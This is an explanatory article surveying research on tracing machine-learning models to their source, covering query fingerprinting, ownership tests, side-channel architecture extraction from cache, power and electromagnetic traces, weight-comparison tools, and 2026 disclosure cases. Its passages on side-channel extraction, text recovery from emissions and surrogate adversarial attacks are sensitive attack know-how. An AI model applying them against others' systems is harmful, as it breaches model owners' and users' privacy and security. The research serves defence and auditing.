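*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) identified sources with single pictures, three years before Chen and colleagues did so with pairs. For each candidate, Wang and colleagues searched for a picture whose features are all close to zero. A classifier's final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant for each class, so if the features are zero, only the constants remain. In the classifiers they examined, the constants were nearly equal, so the picture received nearly the same score in every class, whereas an ordinary picture gets most of its score in one or two classes.

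Wang and colleagues measured how unevenly a classifier spreads its scores across classes with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every class has the same score and 1 if a single class has the entire score. For 100 ordinary test pictures per model, the median was 0.941. They then tried pictures made for seven candidate sources on seven classifiers, each built on a different one of those sources. The average coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right source and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The method also distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3 that had the same architecture but different weights.

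This is a much wider gap than the matching proportion often gives, but the method needs the score of every class. If a service returns only the top label, an investigator cannot tell whether the scores were even. The method also requires the developer to have frozen every layer except the last. Wang and colleagues tested it on a traffic-sign classifier with the first 10 of 16 layers frozen, and on a flower classifier with every layer retrained. The coefficient was above 0.839 for every candidate, including the right one, so an investigator would conclude only that the source was unknown or that the developer had fine-tuned it.

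Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on 42 classifiers that suited the older one because each had a single new layer and made all its scores available. Their own method, which uses only labels, was similarly accurate once it had more than ten pairs per candidate. It needs more queries, but it works on services where the older method can't be used.

A classifier is easier to identify when it returns several labels instead of one. *FBI* (2022) identifies families of related classifiers from ordinary, unaltered images. When a model returned its five most likely labels, one query was enough to identify 90% of the families. Training concentrates on getting the top label right, so good classifiers tend to agree on it, but the order of the next few labels is almost specific to each network.

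In *Stealing the Invisible*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) combined this kind of information with the time a service takes to reply. Their candidates were 27 public models, of which 25 were convolutional networks and two were vision transformers. They fine-tuned every layer of each model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and made 15 copies of each with different final weights. They used ten copies of each model to build its profile and the other five as test cases, 135 in all.

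The first stage narrows the candidates by response time, since larger networks usually take longer to answer. Shukla and colleagues recorded the range of response times for each model and shortlisted only those whose range included the unknown model's time. The correct model was on the shortlist in 133 of 135 cases. Response time alone was not enough to identify the model, because the ranges of up to six models overlapped.

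The second stage uses adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to make a network misclassify them. Even when the same picture fools several networks, they often make different mistakes. One might label an altered cat a dog, and another might label it a frog. Shukla and colleagues selected the five altered pictures that best separated the models on the shortlist, compared the unknown model's answers with the stored profiles, and took a majority vote. They identified 88.8% of the test cases on average and 92.59%, or 125 of 135, in their best run, with fewer than 20 queries per model.

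The errors were concentrated in a few models. The method identified 24 of the 27 models in all five test cases, and another in four of five. That makes 124 correct identifications, so even in the best run it can have recognised the remaining two models only once in their ten test cases. The chance of identifying a given model therefore depends on the model, and can be far from the average accuracy of 88.8%.

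The method needs few queries, but it relies on other assumptions. Shukla and colleagues used the five highest scores because labels alone were not enough. Copies of the same network with different weights often gave different wrong labels to the same picture. The investigator also needs pictures similar to the product's training data. Finally, the researchers ran the profiled models and the test models on the same kind of machine, which made response times comparable. A commercial service may run on unknown hardware and serve many other customers, and both affect its response time.

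It is also unclear whether the method identifies a source or just an architecture. Every copy of a given network was fine-tuned from its public release. Shukla and colleagues did not include a model with the same architecture trained from scratch, which is the case a licence holder would most need to rule out.

### Short lists and laboratory models

All these methods choose from a list of candidate models, and the lists were short. Wang and colleagues argued that this was realistic, because only a few good pretrained models were publicly available for any common task. Google's machine-learning service at the time offered InceptionV3 and some versions of MobileNet for image classification. Today an investigator has far more candidates. With 50 pairs per candidate, Chen and colleagues' test needs 100 pictures for each one, so testing 200 candidates would take 20,000 pictures, which the service's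 operator might well notice.

The researchers also built the classifiers they tested. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing a commercial product. They followed the official tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's CNTK toolkit and PyTorch as a customer would, and correctly identified the source of a classifier from each. They ran the Google example on their own computers and, for ethical reasons, did not test the live models of Google's customers. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Shukla and colleagues tested a live commercial service.

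Chen and colleagues assumed that the investigator knows the size and format in which the model receives its pictures. A live service that crops or resizes pictures first can spoil the match between the two pictures of a pair. Chen and colleagues tested only image models, but they expected the same strategy to work on language models, which now have answer-based tests of their own.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*, tested models from real products, although they extracted the files from the apps instead of querying a service. They compared 35 TensorFlow Lite models from 20,000 Android apps with one popular pretrained model, and the similarity scores agreed with what the file names suggested. File names are weak evidence of a model's source, so this is better evidence that the method runs on real models than that its answers are right.

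### Newer tests of ownership

Li and colleagues' method tests whether a suspect model was built from one particular model, which is what that model's owner would want to know. It gives each model a set of ordinary pictures and an altered version of each, and measures the distance between the model's two outputs for every pair. The list of distances describes the model's behaviour, and two models with similar lists probably have a common origin. The lists can be compared even if one model sorts flowers and the other sorts dogs, because each distance is between two outputs of the same model.

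The researchers tested 144 pairs of related models, derived from ResNet18 and MobileNet V2. They counted a result as correct only if the related pair scored higher than all 71 unrelated pairs in its comparison group. The method was correct for 132 of the 144 pairs (91.7%). It recognised all four models that had been fine-tuned in every layer, while a comparison of exact weights recognised none. All 12 failures were new networks of a different design, trained on another model's answers.

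Li and colleagues also sensibly proposed collecting several models that are similar to the owner's but were built independently, and using the highest score among them as the threshold instead of a universal value. If the collection is varied enough, this gives an auditor some idea of how similar such models usually are to the owner's.

Published accuracy figures in this field may overstate how well the methods work. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) compared existing ownership tests with a very simple one of their own, which takes pictures that the owner's model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. On two standard collections of test cases, one of them from Li and colleagues, the simple test did about as well as the more elaborate ones. Godinot and colleagues concluded that many of the cases were too easy.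 Most methods caught every copy that had been compressed or fine-tuned, and differed mainly on networks trained to imitate another model's answers.

They measured the share of copies a test catches while flagging no more than 5% of unrelated models. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but 5% is a high rate for accusations. An owner who checked 1,000 innocent products would accuse up to 50 of them. Godinot and colleagues also point out that fingerprints, unlike watermarks, have no theoretical guarantee about false alarms, so the rate has to be measured on realistic cases.

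Ownership tests can mistake one model for a copy of another. In a small example, *Holmes* (2025) fine-tuned VGG16 and ResNet18, both pretrained on ImageNet, on different datasets and applied a test called dataset inference. The test wrongly judged each classifier to be stolen from the other. *Holmes* suggests that the models had probably learned similar common features. If so, false accusations are most likely among models for similar tasks, which are the ones an owner is most likely to suspect.

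The most recent work, *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), extends ownership tests to models that no longer produce a single label. In these models, a developer has reused a classifier's copied layers to draw boxes around objects or to mark which pixels belong to which object. The test resembles Chen and colleagues' but uses groups of ten pictures instead of pairs. Geng and colleagues alter the pictures so that the owner's model finds the same kinds of object throughout a group, while independently trained models find different ones. They reduce each of the suspect model's answers, whatever its form, to a list of the kinds of object present, and measure how well the lists agree within each group.

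The probability that a randomly chosen copy scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model was above 0.8 in all 18 combinations of task and dataset, and at least 0.97 in 13 of them. Guessing would give 0.5. In each combination the original and the repurposed model worked with the same categories of object, so the results don't cover cases where a developer changes both the task and the categories.

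Geng and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an existing one. For classifiers, the probability fell to between 0.445 and 0.559 on the three datasets, so the test was useless. Li and colleagues' 12 failures were similar. A network trained by imitation can do the same job without containing any of the original layers, and it may lack the features that these tests depend on.

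## Recognising an architecture from timing, power and electromagnetic traces

An investigator who has neither the model file nor informative answers may still be able to observe the computer while it runs the model. The simplest method is to time each whole reply, which Shukla and colleagues did to shorten a list of candidates. A network runs as a series of steps, and an investigator who can observe each step separately learns much more. This is usually enough to work out the architecture, but very rarely the weights.

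### Why a running network leaves a trace

The layers of a network run in a fixed order, and each kind does a characteristic amount of work. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, which takes a huge number of multiplications. A pooling layer only averages neighbouring numbers or keeps the largest. A fully connected layer uses each weight once but must fetch many weights from memory. The kind and size of a layer therefore affect how long it takes, how much data it moves to and from memory, and how much power the chip draws. A record of any of these over time is a trace. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of the field by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), reports that convolutions appear in power traces as long repetitive stretches and some simpler operations as sharp spikes.

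An invented network with three layers takes a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, as input. The first layer has 16 filters, each covering 3 by 3 positions in three colours, which makes 432 weights. It produces 16,384 numbers. The second, a pooling layer, halves the height and width, leaving 4,096 numbers. The third is fully connected and uses 40,960 weights to turn these into ten scores.

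The first layer does 442,368 multiplications and the third only 40,960, so a power trace would show a long burst of work, a brief lull and a shorter burst. Memory traffic would also reveal the layer sizes. The chip reads 3,072 input values and 432 weights, then writes 16,384 values. It reads those back, which shows that a new layer has begun, and writes 4,096. Finally, it reads the 4,096 values and another 40,960 weights, and writes ten values. The 16,384 values could be 16 grids of 32 by 32 or 64 grids of 16 by 16. But 64 square filters over three colours would need 192 weights at 1 by 1, 768 at 2 by 2, and more at larger sizes, so the first layer must have 16 filters of 3 by 3.

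The trace would not show the weights, because the chip does the same 442,368 multiplications whether a weight is 0.2 or −0.7. It would show that the model outputs ten scores, but not whether they stand for digits or dog breeds, and it would contain nothing about the training pictures. A matching trace, like a matching list of layers, can therefore suggest a source model but can't prove that anyone copied its weights.

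### Recognising a public network from a shared machine

Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much a program with no special privileges can learn about a network running on the same computer. The program never queries the network and instead relies on the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on one machine share. When the network runs a convolution, the processor loads the deep-learning toolkit's convolution code into the cache, and for a short time any program can reach that code faster than usual. By repeatedly timing its access to the code for each kind of layer, the program learns the number of layers and their approximate order. This works only if both programs use the same shared copy of the toolkit.

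Hong and colleagues tracked eight kinds of operation, and their counts were nearly right after a single prediction. On average, the counts were off by a total of 2.3 for ResNet50, which has 173 such operations, and by 1.1 for VGG19, which has 62. The errors fell in different places each time, so the researchers could not find a rule for filtering them out.

Hong and colleagues then used the counts to identify the network from 13 public image networks, including several ResNets, DenseNets and MobileNets, with 50 observations of each. Average accuracy over five rounds of testing was 90.5% for naming the exact network and 99.4% for naming its family, such as ResNet or VGG. Their best classifier named every network correctly, and they describe such classifiers as potentially "perfect predictors", but the average is a better guide.

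Hong and colleagues present this as a way to identify the pretrained model behind a product. However, they tested only the 13 standard networks, not products built on them, and new final layers would change some of the counts. They also tested no networks outside these 13, so the results don't show how often the method would misidentify an unfamiliar network as one of them.

An observer who is present while the developer trains the product can also see how many layers the training updates, and therefore where the frozen, copied layers end. The weights stayed hidden because the toolkit ran the same code in the same way when Hong and colleagues varied the weights and inputs.

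### Rebuilding an unknown design

Choosing among 13 networks is much easier than reconstructing an unfamiliar design, because the number of possible designs is enormous. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) also relies on a shared cache, but uses the matrix multiplications inside each layer to work out the layer's dimensions. Mohammadi and colleagues give an example in which the weight table measures 64 by 576 and the layer's input has 64 numbers at each position. Dividing 576 by 64 gives nine, so each filter covers a 3 by 3 square of positions.

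This arithmetic usually leaves a small number of possible architectures rather than one. *Cache Telepathy* reports that it cut the candidates for a VGG network from more than 10^35 to 16. Mohammadi and colleagues report a reduction from 5.4 × 10^12 to 16 for VGG-16, and 512 remaining for ResNet-50. The starting figure depends on which designs are counted, so the number remaining is more informative. An attacker could train and compare 16 candidates, but doing so for 512 would be expensive. The method requires the multiplications to run on an ordinary processor and not on a GPU, the graphics chip that runs most large networks.

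Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) studied attacks on GPUs in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*. They focused on devices that carry their own model, such as self-driving cars, where an attacker can open one unit and apply the findings to every other unit of the same product. They assumed that the attacker sees which memory addresses the GPU reads and writes but not the data, so encrypting the data would not prevent the attack.

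Recognising layers is difficult because a GPU splits each one into many small programs. A single convolution can need more than ten, and a typical network has between 65 and 1,500. When the researchers tried to match each program to a kind of layer on its own, about 30% of the matches were wrong. They solved this with a technique from speech recognition, which identifies an unclear word from the words around it. The technique suits networks because layers also follow one another in predictable ways. For example, designers often put a normalisation layer after a convolution, but rarely put a fully connected layer there.

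Hu and colleagues trained their system on randomly generated networks and tested it on well-known designs, so it had to rebuild each design rather than pick it from a list. They measured error as the Levenshtein distance between the recovered and true lists of layers, divided by the length of the true list. The error was 2.0% for VGG16, 4.0% for ResNet34, 6.8% for ResNet152 and 13.2% for NASNet, a very complex network. They could also recover branches and skip connections, because a layer that reads a memory address must take its input from the layer that wrote to it. For ResNet18, the system missed one normalisation layer and wrongly added one ReLU layer. Several combinations of layer sizes still fitted the data, although all belonged to the same family.

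The researchers collected their data from their own GPU with Nvidia's profiling software, which developers use to find out why a program is slow, instead of intercepting traffic inside a real device. The results therefore rest on the large assumption that interception would yield equivalent data. Real interception might be noisier, and adding 30% random noise to the recorded traffic volumes raised the average error on randomly generated networks from 8% to 16%.

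*MERCURY* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2023) studied a chip design that Nvidia has published for running neural networks. The researchers loaded it onto a reconfigurable chip, a kind that cloud providers rent out and several customers can share. The customers' circuits are separate but share a power supply, so one customer's circuit can detect the small voltage changes another's causes. A neural network turned the voltage trace from a single run of the target model into a list of its layers.

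The paper's headline error rate of 1% comes from recordings the system had trained on. On new recordings, the error was 2% when the networks processed handwritten digits and 16% when they processed small colour photographs. Yan and colleagues generated 160 random networks of 2 to 16 layers, recorded each one about 2,900 times, and kept 200 of each network's recordings for the test, so the system had already trained on other recordings of every network in the test. Even the 2% and 16% figures therefore probably understate the error on networks it hasn't seen. Although the system outputs a full list of layers, the experiment is closer to recognising a known network than to rebuilding an unknown one.

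The method's accuracy also depends on where on the chip the observer's circuit sits, which a cloud customer may not be able to choose. The error rose to between 25% and 51% in the five other positions the researchers tried, but fell to between 15% and 23% once the training data included recordings from those positions.

### Transformers

Most of this research concerns convolutional networks. Mohammadi and colleagues list transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, among the architectures that researchers have largely left unexplored. A transformer is a stack of nearly identical layers, each with several attention heads, which compute how parts of the input relate to one another.

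*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) identified transformers from a GPU's power draw and temperature. Cloud providers can divide one GPU between several customers and give each a separate share of its memory and computing units. But the power and temperature sensors measure the whole card, and ordinary users can read them, so a customer can see how another customer's model affects the readings without access to the model itself.

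This approach suits transformers because their power use has a distinctive shape. A translation model writes one word at a time and processes a slightly longer text for each one, so its power use rises in steps. Models with more layers show more steps and draw more power. A convolutional network that the researchers built for comparison drew a steady 27.5 watts.

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested 16 public models from Hugging Face, eight for language and eight for vision. For each group, one classifier identified a model's family, and others then identified the specific model within that family by its number of heads or layers.

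| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Family of a language model (four families) | 89% |
| Family of a vision model (four families) | 84.75% |
| Member of the T5 language family (four models) | 100% |
| Member of Meta's language family (two models) | 100% |
| Number of heads in a vision model, once the family is known | 100% |

Running other work on the GPU at the same time reduced the accuracy only slightly. The figures are less impressive given that four of the eight language models belong to the T5 family, so a classifier that always answered "T5" would be right half the time. In the vision test, one of Google's models and one of Meta's have the same number of layers and heads, the same width and the same input size. Their power traces may therefore hardly differ, which may explain some of the errors.

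All of these tests involved picking a model from a known list. Chaudhuri and colleagues chose this approach because the most popular downloads share a small number of standard configurations. It suits an attacker looking for a common model, but the trace can't single out one fine-tuned version of T5-base, because they all have the same number of layers and heads as the original. The eight language models were also all encoder-decoder models, which have separate parts for reading input and writing output, and the largest had about three billion weights. Most current chat models have only a decoder and can be hundreds of times larger, so the accuracy figures may not apply to them.

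A trace taken closer to the chip can show the layers one by one. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded the radio emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. It was running Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta language model with about a billion weights. The trace of one generated token (a word or part of one) shows the initial lookup, then 16 transformer layers, then the final step that scores every possible next token. An observer could count the layers by eye, but the researchers did not try to tell one model from another.

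One study aimed to recover the text a model produced. In 97.2% of cases, its system recognised which of 50 sensitive words the model had just produced. Training the system required a second device running the same model, so an attacker repeating this on a product would first have to find out which model it contained. This gives attackers another reason to identify a source model, and the victim would be the product's user rather than its developer.

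### Why weights are much harder to recover

Observing a single run can be enough to recover an architecture, but recovering weights takes far more observation. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, an attack that recovered weights from a small Nvidia GPU through its radio emissions. It needed about 15 million recordings over ten days, physical access to the device, chosen inputs and prior knowledge of the architecture.

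In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) made this more efficient and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network. They then measured emissions from a desktop GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, which were detectable 100 centimetres away and through glass. The traces showed how many tokens the model generated, because each token takes a separate pass through the network, and larger batches of prompts visibly took longer.

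The test on weights was much more limited. For each of three tables of weights in the first layer, Horvath and colleagues assumed the attacker already knew seven weights and had to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the true value ranked first for one table, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The researchers say that exploiting the distant signal is not yet practical, and recovering a billion weights would be much harder.

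*Kraken* is still relevant to identifying source models. Horvath and colleagues expect the typical target to be a public model that a developer has adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. An attacker who knows the source model needs to recover only those additional weights. But *Kraken* assumes that the attacker has this knowledge. It describes identifying the architecture from the emissions as the first step of the attack, and its experiments assume that the attacker has already done so.

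### What the architecture is worth to an attacker

Someone who knows only the architecture can train a surrogate, a model of their own with the same design, make adversarial examples on it and hope that they transfer. Hu and colleagues measured how much a better match helps. Their victim was a ResNet18, and they tried to make it give a particular wrong label to pictures from ten ImageNet categories. They used four surrogates at a time and changed only the surrogates' architectures:

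| Architecture of the surrogates | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Mixture of unrelated designs | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| Rebuilt from the trace | 75.9% |

Knowing the family helped, but knowing almost the exact design helped much more. This result comes from one victim on one task, but Yan and colleagues found the same pattern with four small networks. For each victim, adversarial examples transferred best from the surrogate with the recovered architecture. A recovered architecture also gave better membership inference than three random architectures.

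*Energon* reports the highest attack success rates, between 83% and 99% against two of Google's vision transformers, but it gives the weakest evidence that the trace helps. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not compare these attacks with ones built on surrogates of other architectures, so their result can't show how many would have succeeded without the trace.

In all three studies, the trace revealed the model's architecture but not its weights. An attacker who recognises a public architecture can also download its pretrained weights. If the product was built on those weights, they should match it more closely than any of these surrogates do. Hong and colleagues argue that the attacker doesn't need the exact source, because any pretrained model from the same family should do. Hu and colleagues' gap between 43% and 75.9% suggests that the exact architecture matters more than this argument implies,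 at least when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

### Where the observer has to be

Three of these studies require the attacker to be near the hardware. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the device in hand, Alhalawani and colleagues worked right beside the processor, and Horvath and colleagues had to be within about a metre to pick up even the faint signal in *Kraken*. Such access is realistic for a camera, a car or a home assistant that the attacker can buy, but much less so for a model in a guarded data centre.

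The methods in *Cache Telepathy* and in the papers by Hong, Yan and Chaudhuri and their colleagues need no physical access, but the observer's program or circuit has to share hardware with the model. That may be easy on an office computer with several users. In a cloud, the observer first has to get onto the same machine as the product, and none of the accuracy figures account for this step. The Yan and Chaudhuri teams also recreated the shared-hardware setup on their own equipment and did not test a commercial cloud.

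According to Mohammadi and colleagues, *Leaky DNN* (2020) reconstructed networks such as VGG16 on a shared GPU from the delays that occur when the GPU switches between customers. It measured those delays with Nvidia's profiling counters, which Chaudhuri and colleagues say newer GPUs often disable or reserve for administrators. Hu and colleagues also used profiling software, but only as a stand-in for physical interception, so the restriction would not stop an attacker who could open the device.

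The power and temperature readings that *Energon* uses were still open to ordinary users in 2025. When the researchers reported the problem, Nvidia replied that operators should switch the readings off for sensitive uses, including GPUs divided between customers, and that it was considering how much it could safely expose. Hardware defences also exist, but this one is only a setting, and changing it removes the signal *Energon* needs without altering the model.

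## Tracing language models and image generators to their base

Most outsiders can't access the hardware that runs a large language model, but many can read a service's replies or a published settings file. In three cases in 2026, this information was enough to identify the base model.

### Three cases from 2026

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Its launch post did not mention that Cursor had started from another company's model. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a Chinese article on products built from Chinese open models, reports that developers found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in the data the service returned. The first part matches Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The parts "rl", "0317" and "fast" probably refer to reinforcement learning, a date two days before the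 launch, and the faster of the two versions that Cursor sells.

Accounts differ on who discovered the link. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's own staff. Cursor soon confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do better with the next model. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

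Cursor had not disclosed that it used Kimi K2.5, but it was licensed to do so. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership".

On 17 March, the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 as part of a government-backed programme, describing it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. According to Huxiu, developers opened the model's configuration file within hours and found the model type listed as "deepseek_v3". DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use but requires copies to keep the copyright notice. Rakuten had replaced DeepSeek's licence file with its own Apache 2.0 licence. After the discovery, it added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.

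In the third case, HUMAIN, an AI company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced HUMAIN M3 on 2 September as a "100% Saudi Model". The model has 428 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. MiniMax, a Chinese company, gives the same two figures for its open model MiniMax-M3, which SemiAnalysis dates to 1 June. After commenters noticed the matching numbers and names, Sultan Alfaifi, who had published the announcement, said that HUMAIN had built its model on MiniMax's.

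Outsiders may not have uncovered much about the base of HUMAIN's Arabic model. MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches 428B-Parameter Arabic AI Model With Minimax* named MiniMax as HUMAIN's partner in the launch, and on 4 September Dou's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* named the base in its headline. According to Middle East AI News, HUMAIN plans to release the model's weights under the MiniMax Community License, so anyone who builds on the model will have to follow MiniMax's terms.

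The company's own admission settled each case. None of the three clues comes from the values of the weights. The identifier in Cursor's replies is a label the company could have changed. The field in Rakuten's file specifies which architecture to load, and matching weight counts also indicate only an architecture. Anyone could have trained a model with the same architecture from scratch.

Such clues can also mislead. Huxiu lists the Indian company Sarvam AI as having built on DeepSeek, although Sarvam describes its model as trained from scratch. Huxiu's evidence is that the model uses a form of attention and a training method that DeepSeek made popular, and that Sarvam's chief executive said the team admired DeepSeek and learned from it. But DeepSeek had published both techniques for anyone to use, so using them doesn't show that Sarvam copied any weights.

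Investigators need better evidence when a company denies that its model was built on another. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a measure of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro model and the same measure in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied having used Alibaba's model, and the argument continued for days before someone pointed out that unrelated models score only about 0.3 to 0.7 in the same comparison. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) cite this dispute as one reason they built a tool that anyone can run and that always shows the scores of unrelated models beside its result.

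### Weights that have changed a little

Measuring how close two models' weights are works much better than counting how many are equal, because the weights of independently trained language models have almost no similarity, even when their architectures match. Bin Adil and Aamir compared the language model Mistral 7B with a copy whose weights had been rounded to about four bits each. Their cosine similarity was 0.998 out of a maximum of 1. Between the rounded copy and an unrelated model of the same shape, it was 0.003.

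Their tool is meant for Hugging Face, where uploaders can name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody checks it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that more than 60% of models on the hub have no documented parent. The hub held 2.9 million models in July 2026, so if that share still holds, about 1.7 million of them have no parent listed.

A model with seven billion weights takes up roughly 15 gigabytes, and modelDNA reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of it. From each large table of weights, it takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers. The blocks' positions depend on the table's size, role and layer in the network, not on its contents. The tool therefore reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape and can compare the samples number by number.

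The tool compares each sample with stored samples from 37 base models on four measures. The first is the cosine similarity of the weights. The second is how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, the measure from the Pangu dispute. The third compares the short lists of numbers that rescale values between layers. The fourth compares singular values, which describe how strongly a table of weights stretches its input in each of its main directions. A formula combines the four into a probability. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above and labels anything from 0.50 up to 0.90 suggestive but inconclusive.

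Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent, with eight candidate parents for each. The 13 included fine-tuned models, a merged model and some with much more pretraining. The tool ranked the true parent first for all 13, with a probability of at least 0.94. None of 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90, and the highest scored 0.66, which is in the tool's "suggestive" range. With only 107 pairs, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is still 2.8%.

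The tool can also give no answer, as it did for a copy compressed in a format it could not unpack. For SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, it returned "no match" and reported that the layer counts differed. A reader who missed that explanation could easily take the result as evidence that SOLAR is independent, although it has a parent among the public models.

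### Merged models

Many models on the hub are merges, which combine the weights of several parents, often as a weighted average. If y is the sample from the merged model and x₁, x₂ and so on are the samples from its parents, then

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the α's add up to 1

because the tool took every sample at the same positions. Finding the proportions α should then be a simple fitting problem. The difficulty is that the parents are usually fine-tuned versions of one base and are almost identical, so very different proportions fit nearly as well. Bin Adil and Aamir get round this by subtracting the base, x₀, from everything:

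y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Only the change from each parent's own fine-tuning remains. Changes from different training runs point in nearly unrelated directions, so only one set of proportions fits well.

The method worked on merges with published recipes. Monarch-7B combines three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the case ambiguous, because the leftover error was too large to rule out an ordinary fine-tuned model. The investigator also has to supply the list of possible parents. When the list omitted another model's true parent, the method assigned a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent.

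### How closely two models are related

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, sorted more than 110 pairs of language models into three groups: models with independent origins, models of different sizes from one developer's series, and models built on the same base. They first computed the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries or, equivalently, of its squared singular values. Listing the norms layer by layer gives a curve for each model, and a pair's score is the correlation between its two curves, with the shorter one stretched if the models differ in depth.

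Pairs of models built on the same base scored close to 1, pairs from the same series scored lower, and independent pairs scored lowest. Pairs that shared a base still scored high after rounding, pruning (setting small weights to zero) or merging. Models of different sizes in one series have similar curves because the developer trained them in the same way, not because they share weights, so a middling score is not evidence of copying.

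Fine-tuning barely changes the size curve, so the curve can help find the base but can't show how far the developer has moved from it. To measure that distance, the researchers compare the 256 main directions of each table and average the agreement over the three that agree least. When they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a small set of instructions, its agreement with the original was 0.976 with a tenth of the set and 0.889 with the whole set. Alibaba's own "thinking" version of Qwen3-4B scored only 0.184 against its base, although its size curve still scored 0.999. An attacker working from the public weights would want to know this distance, but measuring it also requires the deployed model's weights.

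### Telling ancestry from similar behaviour

Two models can behave alike without sharing any weights, for example when a developer distills one into a new, randomly initialized network.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, designed a test on model weights that separates such imitators from real descendants. It applies to residual networks, which include nearly all current language models. Each block computes a correction and adds it to its input. To compute the correction, the block uses a table W_in to expand the data and a table W_out to bring it back to its original width d. Multiplying the tables gives a square table M = W_out W_in.

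After training, M always has a strong component along the identity, the table that leaves its input unchanged. Independently trained models share this component, so it says nothing about ancestry, and Thakur and Khoury remove it:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) · I

Here I is the identity and tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal. They then compute the cosine similarity between the R tables of matching blocks in two models, and average it over all the blocks. They tried this on small language models of about 30 million weights that they had trained themselves:

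| What happened to the original model | Average score against the original |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA, then merged back | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned in full | 0.980 |
| 30% to 70% of weights removed | 0.937 |
| New model trained to imitate it | 0.002 |
| Unrelated model of the same design | 0.003 |

The imitators agreed with their teachers' answers more often than before distillation, yet their scores were no higher than those of strangers.

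A comparison of public models gave similar results. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B and a fine-tuned version called Vicuna both scored above 0.99 against the original. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336, and seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored 0.0004 or less. Even a heavily retrained descendant therefore scored far above the independently trained models, although the score alone would not distinguish a descendant from, say, a merge with another model.

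The test can also withstand some attempts to hide a model's origin. Reordering the units inside a block scrambles the model's weight tables without changing its answers. In four public model families, this destroyed more than 93% of the signal in a direct weight comparison. The reordering didn't affect Thakur and Khoury's score, because the product W_out W_in doesn't depend on the order of the units. Training a small network to lower its score worked, but getting the score reliably below the threshold made the network 12% worse at its task.

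Thakur and Khoury set the threshold at the highest score among independent models. With seven such models, this guarantees only that the probability of a false match is at most one in eight, however far a score is above the threshold. The score is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two related models came first. Both models must also have the same depth and width.

Many models start from one model's weights but are trained on data from another. Huxiu describes Alpie, an Indian model whose documentation traced it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own R1. A test that compares weights would identify Qwen, while one that compares answers might identify either Qwen or R1.

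### Language models that only answer questions

Tests on weights don't work on a service that keeps its weights private. The tests on image classifiers compared labels, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) restore a fixed set of labels by asking multiple-choice questions.

Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from a public exam collection and keeps the 40 that best identify a particular source model. The source model must confidently choose the same option on each question, even when the options are reordered. That option must also be wrong, because any capable model may find the right answer, while an unrelated model should not usually make the same mistake. This resembles Godinot and colleagues' simple test of shared errors. Stemma then asks the suspect model each of the 40 questions with the options in four different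 orders, and the score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source's.

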